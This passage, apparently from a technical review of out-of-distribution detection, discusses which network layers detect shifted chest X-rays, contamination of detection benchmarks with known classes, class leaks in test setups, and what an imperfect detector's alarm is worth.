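Earlier layers also helped in a medical test, but the best layer depended on what had changed. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In one test, the training scans showed no pacemakers or other devices, and the off-distribution scans showed pacemakers. In the other, the training scans were all of men and the off-distribution scans were of women. The AUROCs were:

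| Score | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best layer chosen afterwards | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The last hidden layer did worse than softmax confidence, and leaving it out of the sum improved detection by 6 to 7 percentage points. The best single layer for detecting pacemakers was different from the best one for detecting women's scans. Grey squares and white rings that the researchers added to X-rays were also easiest to detect at different depths, so they suggest running several detectors at different depths, each with its own threshold. This covers more kinds of change, but each added detector can raise its own false alarms.

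These are covariate shifts. A woman with fluid around her lungs still has the condition that the classifier was trained to recognise, so ideally the network would classify her scan correctly. Much of network design aims to keep such changes from affecting the prediction. For example, developers randomly crop and recolour training pictures. If a detector overlooks a harmless change, that may therefore be a sign that the network handles the change well.

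Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether the goal is to handle changed images or to detect them, because the two can conflict. In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain predictions on a large set of other images. This improved detection of most kinds of new objects but lowered accuracy on changed images of known classes by more than 10%.

Whether a hospital should flag a group of changed scans depends on how often the classifier is wrong on them and how much harm the errors do. Suppose a wrong result is as bad as 20 extra readings by a radiologist, and the radiologist would get the case right. Flagging the group is then worthwhile if the classifier errs on more than 5% of its scans. The hospital can estimate this error rate from labelled scans of women or of patients with pacemakers, but not from a detector's AUROC. For a disease outside the list of classes,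 every answer is wrong, so flagging is the right choice.

Cluster density is also a poor way to find individual errors, because an unusual picture can be easy to classify and an ordinary-looking one can lie on the boundary between two classes. Postels and colleagues blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, then measured how well each score separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The density method of Mukhoti and colleagues had an AUROC of 67%, compared with 78% for softmax entropy and 85% for the averaged predictions of several networks. In a driving simulator with changing light and rain, the density method scored 47%, worse than chance, while the softmax score reached 85%.

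### Known classes in the test set

Benchmark scores can also be too low because some of the "unfamiliar" pictures contain known objects. In the sample from Places that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, 59.5% of the clear cases did. On a test set with that share, a perfect detector at the usual threshold would reject every truly unfamiliar picture and accept 95% of those with known objects, including the ones labeled "unfamiliar". Its measured FPR95 would therefore be $0.595\times95\%=56.5\%$, and its AUROC would be about 70%.

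Contamination can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector misses 20% of the truly unfamiliar pictures and wrongly rejects half of the known objects because their backgrounds are unusual. Its measured FPR95 is $0.405\times20\%+0.595\times50\%$, or about 38%, so it looks much better than the perfect detector.

This is why Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned NINCO by hand. A picture's original label does not rule out other objects, since a photograph labelled "kitchen" may also show a microwave, which is an ImageNet class. Filtering with a classifier would bias the test. It would miss known objects that the classifier fails to recognise, and it would remove the pictures on which detectors most need testing, those of unfamiliar objects that the classifier mistakes for known classes.

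A mistake in choosing the classes can do even more damage. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. Memos, the class meant to be unfamiliar, had been in the training data, and the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After he removed memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

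He turned this into a test for such leaks. It raises a warning if a linear classifier trained with labels separates the suspect class almost perfectly but no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 0.65. In controlled trials, the test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he attributes to the pair's difficulty, not a leak. Low scores on standard benchmarks are therefore unlikely to come from this mistake.

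### What an imperfect alarm is worth

A detector that misses many unfamiliar inputs can still be useful if it catches the most harmful ones. *MOOD* offers some support for this, because detectors had higher AUROCs in the settings where prediction errors grew most on off-distribution materials. But it covers only a few tasks, all outside image classification, and compares whole test sets. The poor results on corrupted pictures show that this pattern need not hold for single inputs.

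An alarm from a weak detector can justify a closer look, but the lack of one is little evidence that an input is familiar. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 30% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of normal ones. Among the inputs it accepts, 0.07% are still unfamiliar, compared with 0.1% before the check. That reduction may be worthwhile if the check takes little compute and the other safeguards stay in place. These figures assume that inputs are unfamiliar by accident, and results on such inputs do not carry over to inputs designed to deceive the detector.
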